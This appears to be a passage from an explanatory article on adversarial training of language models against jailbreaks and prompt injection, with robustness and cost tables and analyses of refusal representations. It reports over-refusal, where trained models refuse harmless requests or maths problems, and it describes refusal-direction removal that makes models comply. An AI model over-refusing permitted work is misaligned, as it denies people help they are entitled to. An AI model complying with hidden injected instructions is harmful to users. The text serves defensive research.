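The matrix R selects a few directions in the activations. The correction replaces the values along those directions with learned ones, Wh + b, and leaves the rest unchanged. It must be applied to the last 20 tokens of the input, because an attack on earlier tokens can otherwise reach the output through the attention layers.

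They tested this on classifiers built from language models. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

| Training | Operations per step (trillions) | Clean accuracy | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 98% | 97% |
| R2D2 | 3,750 | 100% | 58% |
| LAT | 167 | 95% | 2% |
| CAT | 185 | 98% | 8% |
| Small correction and pruned copy | 140 | 98% | 15% |

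The reduction in compute is modest, at 16% here and about 30% on average over three models. Memory use falls much further. For Qwen 2.5 3B, peak memory was 14.8 GB, compared with 56.4 GB for LAT, which could make training possible on a much smaller GPU. But LAT was considerably more robust. Random tokens fooled the Qwen classifier 6% of the time after LAT and 38% of the time after training with the method that uses less memory. The experiments don't measure over-refusal, because the models only classify film reviews and don't respond to requests.

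### A gentler method for chat models

LAT usually trains against one perturbation at a time, aimed at one fixed harmful reply. Chen and colleagues argue that this covers too few of the ways a jailbreak can work, such as role-play or hiding a request in computer code. Their method looks for 64 perturbations at once without specifying a reply. It adds each perturbation vₖ at an early layer, measures the average shift cₖ it causes at a later layer, and puts the shifts side by side in a matrix C. The attack then maximises the nuclear norm of C, which is the sum of its singular values.

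This norm is large if the shifts are long and point in different directions. If two shifts of length 1 point the same way, the matrix has a single nonzero singular value, √2, so the norm is about 1.41. If they are at right angles, both singular values are 1 and the norm is 2. Maximizing the norm therefore favours perturbations that change the model's behaviour in different ways. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under all of these perturbations, while a KL penalty keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

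In the next table, the jailbreak score is the average harmfulness of replies across seven attacks, calculated from Chen and colleagues' figures. Lower scores are better. Ability is the average accuracy on GSM8K and the two other tests.

| Model | Training | Jailbreak score | Refusals on OR-Bench | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 15.7 | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| | LAT | 6.6 | 38.4% | 61.9% |
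| | Target-free | 4.2 | 19.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 29.4 | 5.6% | 79.4% |
| | LAT | 10.2 | 21.5% | 75.1% |
| | Target-free | 4.1 | 12.5% | 76.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 50.8 | 1.2% | 58.1% |
| | LAT | 12.7 | 4.7% | 56.8% |
| | Target-free | 5.3 | 4.2% | 57.3% |

The target-free method does better than LAT in every comparison, though it still roughly doubles Llama 3's refusals of harmless requests. Much of its gain in robustness over LAT is against an attack that hides requests in code, where LAT barely helped. Its lower refusal rate may be due to the training data rather than the new attack. Chen and colleagues included 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench, so the model was trained on the kind of request used in the test.

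Finding all 64 perturbations takes about 0.8 seconds, roughly as long as finding one for LAT, but needs about 64 times the memory for activations. Searching for fewer perturbations would save memory, although the method was noticeably less robust with 16.

### Larger models and stronger attackers

Adversarial training takes roughly the same multiple of ordinary training compute as models grow. In He and colleagues' estimates, a LAT step takes about seven times the compute of an ordinary step for models with 1.4, 3 and 8 billion weights. But size alone doesn't seem to make a model more robust. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within six model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion weights.

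Nikolaus Howe and colleagues also used classifiers to compare attack and defence in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, first published in 2024. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to become robust, but more compute overall, because each example takes more compute to process. Attackers who used more compute succeeded steadily more often, even against adversarially trained models. For the models in the study, improving the attack took less compute than improving the defence by the same amount, though the trend suggested that defenders of much larger models might eventually gain the advantage.

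### Developers' use against prompt injection

Companies have also used adversarial training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that an AI agent reads. The agent should ignore those instructions and continue the user's task, so refusing everything isn't a solution either.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind described fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 on prompt injections produced by automated attacks. It reported fewer successful attacks without a significant loss in ordinary performance, but warned that no model is immune. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that it had exposed Claude to prompt injections during reinforcement learning, and that attacks on its browser agent still succeeded about 1% of the time. In December 2025, OpenAI described training an attacking model to find new injections for its Atlas browser agent and then training the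 agent against them. The company compared prompt injection to online fraud and did not expect to solve it completely.

These accounts show that adversarial training is practical for large commercial models, but they are weak evidence about its costs. Each company tested its own product, and outsiders can't retrain the models without the attacks to see what changed. A 1% attack success rate is also less reassuring for an agent that reads thousands of pages, because an attacker can plant many injections and needs only one to work.

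### What happens to refusal inside the model

Refusals may spread to harmless requests because the model represents them similarly to harmful ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of three chat models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifiers did this well, but they misclassified harmless requests that the models wrongly refuse. If two requests have similar activations, a training step that makes the model refuse one will tend to make it refuse the other.

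However, the classifiers may have learned to recognise dangerous topics rather than harmful intent. Their harmless examples were everyday instructions, which rarely mention weapons or drugs, so training did little to teach them the difference between asking how a poison works and asking how to use it. Training them on harmless and harmful requests about the same topics would show whether the model represents intent separately. If it does, better training data could reduce over-refusal without making jailbreaks easier.

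Adversarial training also changes how the model represents refusal. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses, and that removing this direction makes it comply. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), Alexandra Abbas and colleagues examined the effect of LAT on Llama 2 7B. They took the differences between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions and looked for the main directions in which those differences varied. After LAT, two directions accounted for about 75% of the variation, considerably more than in models with other kinds of safety training.

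A more concentrated representation is easier to study and easier to remove. The LAT model resisted better than other models when Abbas and colleagues removed refusal directions calculated from those other models. But removing the direction calculated from the LAT model itself did more damage than the same attack did to the other models. The attack requires access to the weights or activations, so it is mainly a concern for models whose weights are public.

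### Forgetting or over-refusal?

A model that refuses a question gets it wrong, so a low test score can mean lost ability, over-refusal or both. If the model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right, its accuracy is

$$A=(1-r)\,a$$

Le and colleagues' LAT version of Llama 3 had 45.8% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for the original. If it refused none of the problems, its accuracy in maths really fell by about 30 points. If it was still as good at maths as the original, it must have refused 39% of the problems. The R2D2 model refused to tell a story, so this model could have refused maths problems, though that seems odd.

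Real damage could also lower maths scores much more than MMLU scores, because a maths answer takes several steps and one mistake can spoil it. If a problem has eight steps and all must be right, a fairly small fall in accuracy at each step, from 96.5% to 90.7%, would cut overall accuracy from 75.4% to 45.8%. A multiple-choice question like those in MMLU needs only one choice, and testers often read that choice from the model's probabilities without letting it write a reply, which also hides refusals.

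Adversarial training probably causes both forgetting and over-refusal. The R2D2 model had not forgotten how to tell stories, since it told one when asked more politely, and the OR-Bench results are over-refusal by definition. The smaller losses on MMLU are harder to explain by refusals and look more like forgetting. The large maths loss could be either. The following tests help to tell the two apart, using only harmless questions that the original model answered correctly.

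| Test | Result if the model is over-refusing | Result if it has lost ability |
|---|---|---|
| Read the failed answers | Mostly refusals | Mostly attempts with mistakes |
| Reword the question in a different style | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy stays low |
| Begin the reply with the first words of a normal answer | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy stays low |
| Compare the probabilities of the right and wrong answers | Close to the original model's | Worse than the original model's |
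| Fine-tune briefly on helpful replies about other subjects | Accuracy recovers quickly | Accuracy recovers little |

Each test should use the chat template and system prompt that users will get. A comparison model trained on the same data without the attacks is also useful. If it loses as much ability as the adversarially trained model, the fine-tuning data are the likely cause, and weakening the attack won't help.

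Over-refusal and lost ability also need different remedies. For over-refusal, the first thing to try is adding harmless but dangerous-sounding requests to the utility data and training on harmful requests in more varied styles. For lost ability, the utility data should include worked examples of the affected tasks, and a KL penalty or a smaller perturbation budget may limit the damage.
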